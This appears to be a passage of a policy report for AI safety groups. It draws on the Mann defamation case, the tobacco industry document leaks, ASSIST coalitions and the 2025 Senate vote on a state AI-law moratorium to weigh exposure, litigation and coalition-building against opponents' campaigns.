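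The judge also penalised Mann for how he had presented his losses. Mann said the articles had cost him research grants. At the trial, his lawyers showed the jury an enlarged chart that listed one grant as $9,713,924. They had corrected that figure to $112,000 when exchanging evidence before the trial, but they did not tell the jury. They later argued that they had expected the defendants to raise the correction. In D.C. Superior Court's *Order Denying Plaintiff's Motion to Reconsider* (2026), Irving said this explanation strained credulity and found that Mann and his lawyers had acted in bad faith.

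Mann denies that he or his lawyers did anything wrong. DeSmog's *Climate Scientist Michael Mann Fights New Court Penalties in 2024 Defamation Trial* (2025) reported that the judge had refused to let his lawyers show the jury the corrected data. That may be a fair complaint about the ruling, but it does not explain why the lawyers put the wrong figure on the chart. The penalty was small, at $16,762.82 to Simberg and $11,404.80 to Steyn, but the finding of bad faith is far more damaging to a scientist whose opponents accuse him of manipulating data.

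The January 2026 order settled the amount of the penalty, which cleared the way for an appeal. Mann's lawyers had said they would challenge the cut in damages. The verdict still stood, and Mann hopes it will help other scientists facing malicious attacks. It shows that a jury can find an accusation of scientific fraud both false and malicious. There is no evidence yet that it has discouraged anyone from making such accusations, and the writers may still get it overturned on appeal.

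### Results compared with costs

| Case | Response | Time | Known cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Virginia | Asked the courts to cancel the demands | 21 months | $570,698 | The court cancelled them |
| NOAA | Gave data and officials' messages, withheld scientists' emails | At least five months of negotiation | Not published | Smith widened the demand but never enforced it in court |
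| UCS | Refused, but sent public documents | Over three months of correspondence | Not published | UCS kept its internal emails |
| Encode | Objected in writing, then publicised the subpoena | A few months | Free legal help worth up to tens of thousands of dollars | OpenAI did not pursue the objection |
| Mann | Sued his attackers | Over 13 years by January 2026 | $505,518 in fee orders and penalties, besides his own side's costs | $6,002 in damages and a verdict open to appeal |

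Encode's objection achieved about as much as the university's court case, for far less money. But OpenAI could have asked a judge to enforce its subpoena, and might have if the documents had mattered more to its case. The university faced an official who issued a new demand after losing in court, so a letter of objection probably wouldn't have stopped him. Both cases are also famous and involved unusually broad demands, and a group that refused a narrow, relevant subpoena would probably lose.

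Mann's suit had the worst financial result, since the outstanding orders against him total 84 times the damages he was awarded, though he may think the jury's finding was worth it. An AI safety laboratory accused of faking its results can usually get a more useful finding by publishing its transcripts and asking an independent researcher to check them, as Hausfather's team did for NOAA's record. It should consider suing only if a specific false statement is causing serious harm, the author has refused to correct it, and the laboratory can afford to lose. It must also be willing to hand over its emails, because the defendant can demand them as evidence.

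A research group that receives a demand should prioritise protecting confidential sources and unpublished work, while offering the data and methods others need to check its results. An advocacy group has more to fear from revealing its donors and its plans for a bill. Either can answer a reasonable question, such as whether Musk funds it, in a single signed sentence while objecting to the rest of the demand. A lawyer should check that sentence first, because a careless statement could weaken the objection. Anyone who receives a subpoena personally, as Calvin and Johnston did, may need separate legal help.

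## Exposing how an opponent campaigns

Even if an organisation rebuts every claim and wins in court, its opponent can attack again with the same money and allies. Exposing the campaign may weaken it. In the cases researchers have documented, tobacco control advocates used exposure more than any other counterstrategy. Matthes and colleagues found it in 22 of the 30 studies they reviewed in 2023. Several studies described more than one counterstrategy, so the numbers below add up to more than 30.

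| Counterstrategy | Studies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exposing industry conduct and false claims | 22 | An Oregon advertisement listed a tobacco tax's supporters on one side and its only opponent, the tobacco industry, on the other |
| Gaining access to decision-makers | 10 | Thai advocates gave officials evidence for keeping the country's ban on e-cigarettes |
| Producing and using evidence | 10 | Ukrainian advocates showed that cigarettes cost more in neighbouring countries, so a higher tax would reduce smuggling out of Ukraine |
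| Complaints and lawsuits | 8 | Nepalese advocates went to the Supreme Court over a tobacco company's deal with the national cricket association |
| Mobilising a coalition | 8 | A Costa Rican group worked with an international coalition of health groups |

These numbers measure how often advocates used exposure, not how well it worked. Few of the studies linked any counterstrategy to a lasting change in policy, and the review's one example, the tighter Finnish advertising ban, followed a complaint rather than exposure. Advocates also tended to combine exposure with lobbying. In the Philippines, they held daily rallies to show that a new bill mirrored the industry's position, while lobbying for the resignation of the senator behind it. The president then pushed for the senator to step down, but it is unclear which tactic persuaded him.

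Success stories are over-represented partly because many of the researchers set out to explain how a country passed a law despite the industry's opposition. Three tobacco cases are more fully documented.

### The Brown & Williamson papers

In May 1994, Stanton Glantz, a tobacco researcher at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), received a box containing 4,000 pages from the files of Brown & Williamson, the third-largest US cigarette company. Merrell Williams, a paralegal, had copied them while working for one of the company's law firms. *The cigarette papers* (Weiner, 1996), an article first published in The Nation, reports that the documents showed the industry had known for thirty years that nicotine was addictive and that smoking caused cancer. A month before the box arrived, the heads of the seven largest tobacco companies had sworn to Congress that they did not believe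 either claim.

Glantz gave the papers to the university library because his office was too small for the visitors who wanted to read them. Only one person at a time could use them at the library, and the librarians decided to scan them for a CD-ROM and a website. Meanwhile, Glantz and his colleagues spent months studying the papers. In Times Higher Education's *Stubbing out the truth*, the team recalls adding papers from other sources, including some that Brown & Williamson had released to counter press stories.

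Brown & Williamson found out in January 1995. It demanded that the library return the papers, close them to readers in the meantime and name everyone who had seen them. The library refused, and the company sued. Its investigators watched people going in and out of the reading room, and the library agreed to close the papers until a court had ruled.

The plan to publish helped the university's defence. Brown & Williamson still had its originals, so it was in effect asking the court to block publication in advance, which US courts rarely do. A judge ruled for the university in May, and on 29 June the California Supreme Court declined to keep the papers closed any longer. Weiner calls this a decisive victory for free speech, but the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press noted that the Supreme Court gave no reasons and did not address the merits. The decision is therefore a weak precedent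 for other groups with leaked documents.

The library put 8,000 pages online over six weeks. In July the *Journal of the American Medical Association* published five articles by Glantz's team, after sending them to eight reviewers instead of the usual three. More than two dozen book publishers turned down the team's book before the University of California Press accepted it. An editor at the New Press said that ten lawyers in a row had warned her the company would sue "whether they have grounds or not".

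By May 2025, the original 1,381 documents had grown into a library of more than 24 million from several industries (Glantz (2025), in *ABC Day One story on tobacco industry documents available here*). A 1998 settlement with 46 US states also required the tobacco companies to dissolve three of their research and lobbying bodies, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*. One was the Center for Indoor Air Research, which had paid for the last stage of James Enstrom's study. The leaked papers helped the states' case, as did many documents that courts had forced the companies to release.

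Brown & Williamson complained that the ruling invited people to steal documents and "launder them" through a library. Weiner, who plainly sided with Glantz, admitted that this was hard to argue with. A safety organisation that welcomes leaks from its opponents cannot object on principle when somebody publishes its own emails, as happened at East Anglia. The two cases differ in how carefully people read the material. Glantz's team studied thousands of pages and submitted its conclusions to reviewers, whereas many of the East Anglia scientists' critics relied on a single line about a "trick".

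Because of the leak, a court order kept Williams from discussing the documents even with his own lawyer for about two years, and the company tried to have him jailed for contempt.

### The attempt to end Glantz's grant

While Brown & Williamson was suing the university, Philip Morris was trying to cut off Glantz's research funding. In 1994 the National Cancer Institute had awarded him $598,686 over three years to study how advocacy affects tobacco policy. One of the project's five parts compared the industry's donations to state legislators with what those legislators did about tobacco.

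*Tobacco Industry Efforts to Undermine Policy-Relevant Research* (Landman and Glantz, 2009) reconstructed the campaign from about 500 industry documents. A Philip Morris draft called "Action Plan: Scientists" proposed using "credible third parties" to question researchers' integrity and their use of public money. It also warned against "raising tobacco's profile on Capitol Hill".

In March 1995 the "130/10 Club" ran an advertisement in *The Washington Times* attacking the grant. The club described itself as citizens who each gave $10 a month to expose government waste. The man who ran it was also president of the American Smokers Alliance, which had received a list of 10,000 names and at least $35,000 from Philip Morris. The company told *USA Today* that it had nothing to do with the attack on Glantz. In July a House committee said in a report that research on campaign donations did not belong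 at the Cancer Institute. The next month, someone asked in a Philip Morris memo who in the Senate could "push what we got in the House".

The argument against the grant had some merit, since a taxpayer may fairly ask why a cancer institute was studying political donations. Donna Shalala, the health secretary, answered that the work was within the institute's mandate because state and local policies were essential to tobacco control. But the campaign was deceptive about who was behind the "citizens".

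Glantz heard about the House plan from a member of his staff, whose sister was an intern in Congress, and alerted his colleagues. In October, 29 prominent doctors and academics signed an advertisement in *The New York Times* accusing tobacco interests of using the budget to block research. The head of the American Cancer Society organised pressure in the home district of John Porter, the congressman leading the effort. In April 1996 the Cancer Institute told Porter's subcommittee that it had stopped funding the study of donations. It moved that money to the rest of Glantz's project, and the Cancer Society gave him $74,000 to continue the study.

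Landman and Glantz did not search the industry's archive for this history until 2006, so the best evidence came ten years too late to help. In 1995 the defenders could point to little more than the industry's obvious self-interest, and they won with the help of allies and a replacement funder. Glantz acknowledges that readers may suspect him of bias in a paper about himself, but the company's memos are public, so anyone can check his quotations.

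### The WHO inquiry and Article 5.3

In 1999 Gro Harlem Brundtland, director-general of the World Health Organization, asked four outside experts to find out whether tobacco companies had interfered with its work. Thomas Zeltner, the head of Switzerland's public health office, led the committee. Its 2000 report drew on company documents that US lawsuits had made public.

The committee found that companies had secretly paid consultants and tried to turn other UN agencies and poorer countries against WHO's tobacco programme. The companies had also prepared to discredit a study of second-hand smoke by WHO's cancer agency. That same year, Elisa Ong and Glantz reported in *The Lancet* that Philip Morris had planned to spend $2 million on this effort in one year, while the study cost between $1.5 million and $3 million over ten years.

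The inquiry also embarrassed WHO, whose own rules had not required advisers to reveal such payments. The findings were more believable because outsiders had written them and because they criticised WHO, which had asked for the inquiry. The committee accepted that nobody might ever be able to measure the harm the companies had done to public health.

Governments could act on the report almost at once because they were about to negotiate a tobacco treaty, the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control. They adopted it in 2003. Article 5.3 requires them to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's "commercial and other vested interests". Guidelines from 2008 advise officials to meet tobacco companies only when strictly necessary for regulation, and to hold those meetings in public where possible. Most countries have joined the treaty, but the United States has signed and not ratified it.

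The timing suggests that the inquiry contributed to Article 5.3, but many negotiators already distrusted the industry. The rule has not ended interference. Stillman and Wipfli reported that by 2005 companies in Africa were offering to paint buildings in their brand colours to get round limits on advertising. The rule mainly helps advocates by letting them compare what an official did with a standard the government has accepted, so they no longer have to prove bad intentions. When Costa Rica's health minister held a private meeting with industry representatives, for example, advocates called a press conference to denounce it.

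An AI version of Article 5.3 would need to be weaker. The tobacco rule is based on the premise that the industry's interests conflict irreconcilably with public health. But AI companies also make useful products, and regulators need their help to understand and test new models. A requirement to disclose meetings between officials and AI companies would be easier to defend, especially if it also covered meetings with safety groups.

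### The "truth" campaign

The 1998 settlement also paid for a new body, the American Legacy Foundation, to discourage young people from smoking. The companies had to pay $250 million into its public education fund in 1999 and $300 million in each of the next four years. The foundation spent the money on "truth", a national advertising campaign that began in 2000. The campaign targeted rebellious teenagers with evidence of the companies' manipulation, because research suggested this was the best way to put them off smoking.

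In a 2005 evaluation, Matthew Farrelly and colleagues compared parts of the country that had received more of the advertising with parts that had received less. They used annual surveys of about 45,000 students and adjusted for differences in cigarette taxes and state spending on tobacco control. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates such programmes, the share of students who smoked fell by 7.3 percentage points between 1999 and 2002, to 18.0%. Without the campaign, it would have fallen to an estimated 19.6%. The campaign therefore accounted for about 22% of the decline, or roughly 300,000 fewer young smokers.

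This estimate warrants caution for three reasons. Cheryl Healton, who co-wrote the evaluation, was the foundation's president. Youth smoking had also been falling since the mid-1990s, although the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an advocacy group, pointed out that the evaluation found a faster decline after the campaign began. Students were not randomly assigned to see the advertisements, so places with more advertising may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for.

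Other studies only partly support the estimate. *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs* (Davis, Farrelly and colleagues, 2009) followed young people over time and found that those who remembered "truth" were less likely to start smoking. But teenagers who already disliked smoking may simply have remembered the advertisements better, and one author worked for the foundation. *Exploring How Exposure to Truth and State-Sponsored Anti-Tobacco Media Campaigns Affect Smoking* found no evidence that seeing "truth" or state advertisements at 18 affected whether people started smoking in the next year or two. This doesn't rule out an effect on younger teenagers, but it suggests any benefit was short-lived.

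Florida started its own "truth" campaign in 1998 and later cut the budget almost to nothing. *Changes in Youth Cigarette Use* reports that smoking among older teenagers there had risen by the second survey after the advertisements stopped. The surveys covered only Florida, so something else may have caused the rise.

The campaign probably reduced smoking for a time, but these studies cannot separate the effect of exposing the companies from the effect of the advertisements' other content, such as the death toll from smoking.

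### Lorillard's suit

The settlement barred the foundation from using its advertisements for a "personal attack on, or vilification of" any person or company. In early 2002 the cigarette maker Lorillard said it would sue over the "truth" advertisements. The foundation sued first, as California Healthline's *American Legacy Foundation Files Suit Against Lorillard to Preserve ‘Truth’ Anti-Smoking Ads* reported, and Lorillard sued a few days later.

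In one of the disputed advertisements, young people parked a wood chipper outside a tobacco company's headquarters and offered to shred its embarrassing reports, including a 1981 document that described teenagers as potential regular customers. In a radio advertisement, a dog walker rang Lorillard and offered to sell it dog urine, because urine and cigarettes both contain urea.

The Delaware Supreme Court ruled for the foundation in 2006. It defined vilifying someone as denouncing them in a way that was both unfounded and abusive. Lorillard did not dispute that the reports existed, and the court thought the young people's tone was usually friendly. The foundation's website, however, had let visitors fill in the blanks of an insulting form letter and email it to tobacco company employees. The lower court had found these emails to be personal attacks, but it ordered no remedy because the foundation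 had removed the feature and Lorillard had blocked the emails for less than $1,000.

The foundation took more than four years to win. Chief Marketer's *‘Truth’ Campaign Wins Court Appeal* reported that the case and funding cuts had hampered the campaign. The judges were interpreting a contract, so their ruling does not show what a group can safely say under defamation law. It does suggest that a group should quote documents its opponent cannot disown and leave ordinary employees alone.

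### Conditions for a successful exposure

Glantz, the WHO committee and the foundation all had the companies' own documents, so the companies could not dismiss their findings as guesswork. AI safety groups rarely have such documents, and evidence of shared staff or similar wording cannot take their place.

A document also has to reveal a deception. One way to check is to compare what the opponent told its audience with what the document shows. Tobacco executives swore that nicotine was not addictive, while Brown & Williamson's files described it as addictive. If the two don't conflict, the document may be private or unflattering, but it doesn't reveal a deception. For example, a memo in which an AI company plans to lobby against a bill reveals no deception if the company opposes the bill publicly.

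Exposure also needs an audience that can act on the information. Teenagers who saw the "truth" advertisements could decide not to smoke, and governments that read the WHO report were about to write a treaty. Voters who learn that Build American AI paid influencers have no equally direct response. A group should therefore decide what it wants before it publishes, such as a correction to a committee's record or a new disclosure rule, and send the evidence to the people who can provide it.

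Finally, someone other than the target should publish the findings if possible. The medical journal that published Glantz's articles was not in a dispute with Brown & Williamson, and its reviewers could have rejected the articles. The foundation managed without an independent publisher, but it quoted documents that viewers could look up.

### Overclaiming and unfair exposure

Accurate facts can still support a false story. Weiner wrote that the House committee acted against Glantz's grant a week after the medical journal published his articles, and presented this as a reaction to them. But *The Washington Times* had published the attack on the grant four months earlier, so the articles cannot have started the campaign.

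Landman and Glantz mention that Kraft Foods, which Philip Morris then owned, had its headquarters in Porter's district. This is weak evidence, because every member of Congress represents some large employer, and they could have left it out without weakening their case. They also quote a memo that is much stronger evidence. It records that Porter's office had assured a lobbyist for the tobacco company RJ Reynolds that a spending measure would block the grant.

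Guilt by association is an unreliable way to identify paid critics. Suppose that an AI safety group has 100 regular critics and that an AI company secretly pays five of them. Four of the five have worked with the company's staff or shared a platform with them, but so have 19 of the 95 unpaid critics, because people in the same field often meet. If the group accuses everyone with such a connection, it will be right about four people and wrong about 19.

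Disclosed funding calls for a different kind of criticism than hidden funding. When the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World began in 2017, its only funder was the cigarette maker Philip Morris International. *Where There's Smoke, There's Fire* (Watts and Freeman, 2019) describes how tobacco control experts questioned the foundation's legitimacy for that reason. Their concern was reasonable, but the foundation was not a front group, because its funding was disclosed. Critics could fairly ask how much control the company had, but could not claim to have uncovered hidden funding. Enstrom had also disclosed his industry money, and he complained in 2007 that he had spent four years answering what he called false and misleading statements by Glantz.

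Safety groups are also unfair when they present ordinary lobbying as a scandal. *Mobilizing to overcome tobacco industry interference in lawmaking* (Kennedy, Gray and Ballweg, 2021) condemns the industry's fight against a California ban on flavoured tobacco. Companies spent over $1 million on advertisements in one month and later spent $21.1 million collecting signatures for a referendum, in which voters upheld the ban in 2022. The advertisements called the ban racist, but its supporters could rebut that claim, and California law allows anyone to seek a referendum. The ban's supporters also advertised, and they had the backing of 150 organisations and an article by a member of Congress.

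AI safety groups lobby and buy advertisements, as AI companies do. If the groups call this interference when a company does it, undecided legislators may stop listening to them by the time they report a real deception.

### Who should do the exposing

AI safety researchers have more to lose from this work than most people. Once a laboratory publishes accusations about an AI company's political spending, readers may wonder whether the laboratory also wants that company's models to fail its tests. Companies may refuse it access to their models. If an accusation is wrong, people have a reason to doubt the laboratory's technical results as well. The laboratory could also face a defamation suit.

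Glantz combined research with exposure for decades, which took up much of his university's time. In 1997 the National Smokers Alliance, which a public relations firm had created for Philip Morris, paid an economist $10,000 to criticise his finding that smoking bans did not reduce restaurants' revenue. The journal that had published the finding rejected the critique after peer review, although Glantz and his co-author made minor corrections. The alliance's president then organised a lawsuit accusing him of scientific misconduct. A court dismissed the lawsuit that November, and UCSF (2000) announced that the university had won the appeal, but the university's staff had spent many hours testifying and preparing documents. Few AI safety groups have a large public university to defend them.

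Journalists and watchdog groups are usually better placed than a testing laboratory to expose how an opponent campaigns. They know how to protect sources and get the other side's response, and nobody relies on them to test AI models. But news organisations can hold back a story for fear of being sued. CBS's lawyers stopped the network from broadcasting an interview with a former Brown & Williamson executive, although the tobacco company had not threatened to sue. Watchdog groups can exaggerate, and OpenAI's subpoena to the Midas Project showed that a small group can be as vulnerable to legal pressure as a laboratory.

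A researcher who receives a leaked document should see a lawyer before copying or sharing it, and should never ask anyone to take more documents. If the lawyer agrees, the researcher can pass the document to an experienced journalist and offer to explain the technical parts. For instance, an email about a failed safety test may look damning to a reporter who doesn't know that the company repeated the test and passed. The researcher should let the journalist investigate who paid whom.

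An advocacy group can reasonably publish such a finding itself if no journalist will, since its job is to influence policy. Suppose it has an invoice showing that an AI company paid the staff of a parents' coalition opposed to a safety bill. It could write:

> On 3 March the coalition told the committee that it had no corporate donors. The invoice below shows that the company paid the coalition's staff that month. The company says the payment was for a separate project. We don't know whether the company saw the coalition's testimony in advance. We have asked the committee to correct its record.

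The parents in the coalition may know nothing about the payment and may sincerely oppose the bill. The group should say so if reporters ask, and should still answer the coalition's arguments.

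## Building a coalition and keeping it together

Opponents find it harder to defeat a coalition than a single organisation because they have to attack several reputations and exhaust several budgets. But allies have their own aims, and an opponent can offer some of them a separate deal.

### What members gain and what it costs them

A coalition gives legislators evidence that a demand has support beyond one group and its donors. Ireland's HPV Vaccination Alliance, for example, included children's and women's rights groups that were clearly separate from the health service. The variety of members probably matters more than their number. When Schmid and his colleagues staged mock debates, adding speakers from the same agency made no reliable difference.

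Allies can supply speakers the organisation lacks. When Beverly Hills, California, considered ending tobacco sales, industry lobbyists attended the early meetings. Kennedy and colleagues, who work for anti-smoking groups, partly credit parent-teacher associations with persuading the council to end sales. Allies can also share the cost of lawyers and research, and reach politicians who distrust the organisation.

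In return, members give up time and some control. Each member has to approve a joint statement, which can take longer than a news story lasts. They may also end up defending a weaker proposal. California's ban on flavoured tobacco passed committee in 2020 only after legislators exempted hookah, premium cigars and pipe tobacco. Tobacco companies then advertised that the bill spared the cigars of the rich while targeting Black and Latino smokers. Because the exemptions were real, the charge was harder to rebut than an invented one.

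The risk of blame for a partner's conduct grows with every new member. If each member has a 5% chance per year of embarrassing the rest, a coalition of 10 has a 40% chance of at least one such incident (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and a coalition of 50 has a 92% chance. The 5% is invented, but any realistic figure would mean regular incidents in large coalitions. Partners may also turn on each other. Schwartz (2005), in *At the Cutting Edge or the Center of the Storm?*, warned state health departments that advocates they had trained might later speak out against them.

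### The attack on ASSIST

The American Stop Smoking Intervention Study (ASSIST) ran in 17 US states from 1991 to 1999. The National Cancer Institute funded the states' health departments, in partnership with the American Cancer Society. Networks of state and local coalitions did much of the work, promoting smoke-free places, higher tobacco taxes, and limits on advertising and on sales to young people. The programme cost $128 million, according to the National Cancer Institute's *American Stop Smoking Intervention Study (ASSIST) Evaluation*.

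Tobacco companies feared the ASSIST coalitions. In a speech written for industry executives in June 1992, Susan Stuntz of the Tobacco Institute, the companies' lobbying body, warned that ASSIST could "peel away from the industry many of its historic allies". The coalitions had already recruited large employers, insurers, trade unions and newspaper publishers' associations. White, Bero and colleagues, in *Tobacco Industry Challenge to ASSIST*, found 166 industry documents about how to counter the programme. The National Cancer Institute published their account, and former ASSIST staff wrote the parts about individual states, so its judgements of how well ASSIST staff responded are its least reliable part.

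The companies used freedom of information laws heavily. All 17 states received a request from Fiscal Planning Services, a firm that Philip Morris had hired. Other requests came from law firms that did not name their clients, and each request drew on what earlier ones had revealed. Washington State's health department spent 360 hours supplying more than 5,000 pages. Colorado's department handed over more than 6,000 pages, then prepared about 5,000 more that nobody collected. Some coalition members felt betrayed when their plans reached the industry.

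The companies and their allies also accused ASSIST of illegal lobbying. In August 1992 three US senators complained to the health secretary in a letter that repeated much of a memo RJ Reynolds had faxed that March. Their objection, that the federal government was paying for one side of a public debate, deserved an answer whoever had drafted it. At the time, federal law let the states use this money to lobby state and local legislators. The industry persuaded Congress to tighten the rules, but the main change covered only later contracts. White and colleagues describe how the complaints ended:

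| State | Result |
|---|---|
| Colorado | Three minor breaches of campaign law, including a mention of a proposed tobacco tax in a newsletter |
| Washington | A $2,500 penalty because the health department had not reported its funding of four programmes |
| Minnesota | The ethics board dismissed 15 of 16 complaints and found that one group had failed to disclose $40 |
| New Jersey | The federal inspector general questioned a $1,470 advertisement, which the Cancer Institute's auditors later accepted |
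| Maine | The assistant attorney general found no evidence that anyone had broken state law |

The accusations did damage even where little came of them. In Minnesota, the health department suspended the whole project during the investigation. In Colorado, 72% of voters supported the tobacco tax in a spring 1993 poll, but only 40% voted for it in November 1994. The industry had spent more than $5 million opposing the tax, so the fall cannot be attributed to the complaints alone.

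Colorado's coalition made itself vulnerable by keeping its files in the health department's offices. It removed them the day after a request for them arrived, but the Tobacco Institute's lawyers sued. The coalition had to surrender the files, including a confidential grant application, because state employees had access to them.

### How ASSIST responded

For years, each state dealt with its requests alone. In February 1996 a consultant called most of the project directors and found that the requests followed a common pattern. ASSIST had already trained its staff in the lobbying rules, and the states now began to share what they knew about the requests.

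Maine was the first state to benefit. When a lawyer there requested every ASSIST document in November 1996, officials invited television crews to film staff searching through boxes. A tobacco lobbyist later gave legislators a notebook of accusations drawn from the files, and ASSIST's national staff quickly produced their own notebook comparing the accusations with those made in other states.

Minnesota's coalition faced a harder test when the tobacco industry sought a weak state law on selling tobacco to young people that would override stricter local ones. A group called the Minnesota Coalition of Responsible Retailers backed the bill and denied any connection with the tobacco companies. Two days before a vote in February 1996, anti-smoking campaigners found an envelope under their office door containing a report from the retailers' lawyer to executives at several tobacco companies. A legislator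 read the report out in the state House, which removed the override, and the sponsors withdrew the bill.

The following year, one member of the health coalition thought it could compromise with the retailers. Then someone overheard a tobacco lobbyist predict that the coalition's members would "eat their own" when they started to lose. The coalition adopted the slogan "Don't eat our own" and won a strong law with no override. The retailers had a real interest in the rules for their shops, and the member was not disloyal for suggesting a compromise.

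Health advocates in New York also used the lobbying laws, complaining that the Tobacco Institute had hidden spending on a plan to override local smoking rules. The institute admitted failing to report $443,072. The advocates' case was stronger than most of those against ASSIST because the institute's own budget showed the payments. Accusations of illegal lobbying remain a common tactic, and *Intimidation against advocates and researchers*, a review covering tobacco, alcohol and processed food, found several examples from the United States.

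### Whether ASSIST reduced smoking

The Badger Herald reported that between surveys in 1992–1993 and 1998–1999, adult smoking fell from 25.19% to 22.17% in the ASSIST states and from 24.41% to 22.3% in the rest of the country. The fall was 0.91 percentage points larger in the ASSIST states.

The National Cancer Institute has published two very different estimates of how many fewer smokers there would have been if ASSIST had been extended to every state. In *Study Shows Strong Tobacco Control Programs and Policies Can Lower Smoking Rates*, an official put the number at about 280,000. Stillman and Schmitt, in *The ASSIST Evaluation*, put it at 1,213,000. The larger figure fits the simple difference between the groups, since 0.91% of the roughly 135 million adults in the other states is about 1.2 million.

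Either figure is right only if ASSIST caused the whole difference. But the institute selected 17 of the 35 states that applied, rather than choosing at random, and their higher smoking rates at the start left more room for a fall. HealthDay's *State Efforts Help Americans Kick Smoking Habit* reported that the difference in cigarettes consumed per person was not statistically significant. On the other hand, states outside the programme copied its methods, which would make its effect look smaller than it was. After 1994, tobacco policies improved at a similar rate in both groups.

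The comparison also covers the whole programme, including its money, staff and training. It is reasonable evidence that ASSIST slightly reduced smoking despite the industry's opposition, but nobody can tell how much of the reduction came from working as a coalition.

### The settlement that split the health groups

ASSIST's members mostly agreed on what they wanted, but in 1997 the wider anti-smoking movement had to decide what it would give up. That June, state attorneys general who were suing the cigarette companies announced a proposed national settlement. The companies would pay $368.5 billion over 25 years, accept regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), limit their advertising, and pay penalties if too many young people kept smoking. In return, Congress would end the states' suits and class actions, bar punitive damages for past misconduct, and cap the damages the companies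 paid each year.

Matthew Myers of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids had taken part in the talks, which many other campaigners learned about from the newspapers. He thought regulation and guaranteed money would save more lives than years of uncertain lawsuits. Stanton Glantz, Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights and the American Lung Association opposed giving the companies legal protection. The lawsuits were forcing the companies to release documents, and damages were one of the few things they feared.

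Both arguments were reasonable, and the movement had no agreed way to choose between them. Health groups formed two rival coalitions. ENACT, which included Myers's group and the American Cancer Society, focused on getting a strong bill through Congress. Save Lives, Not Tobacco rejected any special legal protection for the industry.

Senator John McCain's bill was tougher on the companies than the settlement, although it still capped their annual damages. The companies abandoned it in April 1998 and spent about $40 million on advertisements against it. The Senate removed the cap in May. On 17 June, 57 senators voted to end debate, three short of the 60 required, and the bill died. That November, 46 states made the narrower settlement that paid for the "truth" campaign. It did not protect the companies from private lawsuits, but the FDA did not gain authority over tobacco until 2009.

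Michael Pertschuk, a veteran anti-smoking campaigner, argued in *Smoke in Their Eyes* (2001) that the movement had missed a historic opportunity. He may be right, since going 11 years without FDA regulation was a serious loss. But the companies' advertising and Republican opposition to higher taxes also hurt the bill, and united health groups might not have won the three more votes it needed. The way the talks began did avoidable harm, because it left campaigners with no say in the terms and reason to distrust the person who negotiated them.

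Refusing to compromise had worked in Minnesota, but the national groups that refused may have given up a better law than the one they eventually got. Neither case supports a general rule about compromise, but in both, members had to decide whether to compromise while the fight was under way.

### The 2025 moratorium on state AI laws

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters of the moratorium argued that 50 sets of rules would slow American companies down, especially small ones that cannot afford lawyers in every state. The Senate's version tied the moratorium to federal money for broadband.

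The people who opposed the moratorium on state AI regulation had little else in common. StateScoop reported that more than 260 state legislators objected, and that the association of state technology officers feared it would harm its members' public services and data protection. Reason's *Artificial Intelligence* describes a split among conservatives. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted to protect state laws on recording artists and child sexual abuse material, while Senator Rand Paul objected to federal overreach. Other Republicans worried about jobs and AI-generated impersonations, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). Parents whose children had died after online harms also lobbied senators. AI safety groups wanted states to remain free to regulate the most powerful models.

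Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main sponsor in the Senate, then offered Blackburn a compromise. IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through* reports that the compromise cut the moratorium to five years and exempted laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's images and likenesses. These were Blackburn's main concerns. State laws on dangerous AI models would not have been exempt, so the deal could have satisfied some of the moratorium's opponents and left the AI safety groups with nothing.

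Blackburn accepted the deal but withdrew within 24 hours, saying it could still let technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". Critics had pointed out that the exempted laws would survive only if they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. By the end of the day she was leading an amendment to remove the moratorium, with Democrat Maria Cantwell and Republican Susan Collins, as EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025) recounts. The Senate passed the amendment by 99 votes to 1 at about 4:30 a.m. on 1 July.

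### How far the coalition explains the vote

The margin makes opposition to the moratorium look stronger than it was. *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down* reports that Cruz eventually backed the amendment and acknowledged that many of his colleagues would rather not vote on the matter. Once the moratorium was sure to lose, its supporters had no reason to go on record for it.

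The contest before that was probably close. The Senate had 53 Republicans and 47 Democrats and allied independents. IAPP counted Blackburn among four Republicans who had openly opposed the moratorium from the start. If all 47 senators on the Democratic side had voted to remove it, those four would have made a 51-vote majority. Without Blackburn the vote would have been 50–50, and a tied amendment fails. Other Republicans might also have changed sides, but by this count her decision mattered more than the number of signatures on any list.

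Both sides say outside groups influenced the Senate's decision to remove the AI regulation moratorium. The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on Resounding Rebuke of AI Regulation Moratorium in the Senate* (2025) credits a "massive coalition" that included its own members. According to WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*, Cruz blamed "outside interests" and said the deal could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stayed. The federation had a reason to claim credit and Cruz to shift blame, so their agreement is only moderate evidence that outside groups influenced the result.

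The coalition's breadth probably mattered, since it let Blackburn side with musicians, parents and Republican state officials without joining a campaign by AI safety groups or Democrats. Senate procedure alone would not have removed the moratorium, because the parliamentarian had ruled that it could stay in a budget bill. But Blackburn had worked on child safety for years, and nobody outside her office can tell how much the last day's lobbying added to her existing doubts.

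Opponents of the moratorium also disagreed about what should replace it. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell looked forward to a national framework that "accelerates U.S. leadership", and Blackburn accepted that federal child safety and privacy laws could one day override state ones. A coalition opposing a bill can leave such questions open until it tries to pass one of its own.

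### The coalitions of 2026

The campaign for preemption continued after the vote. Leading the Future's backers launched the super PAC the following month. Late in 2025, Republican leaders tried and failed to attach preemption to the annual defence bill. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

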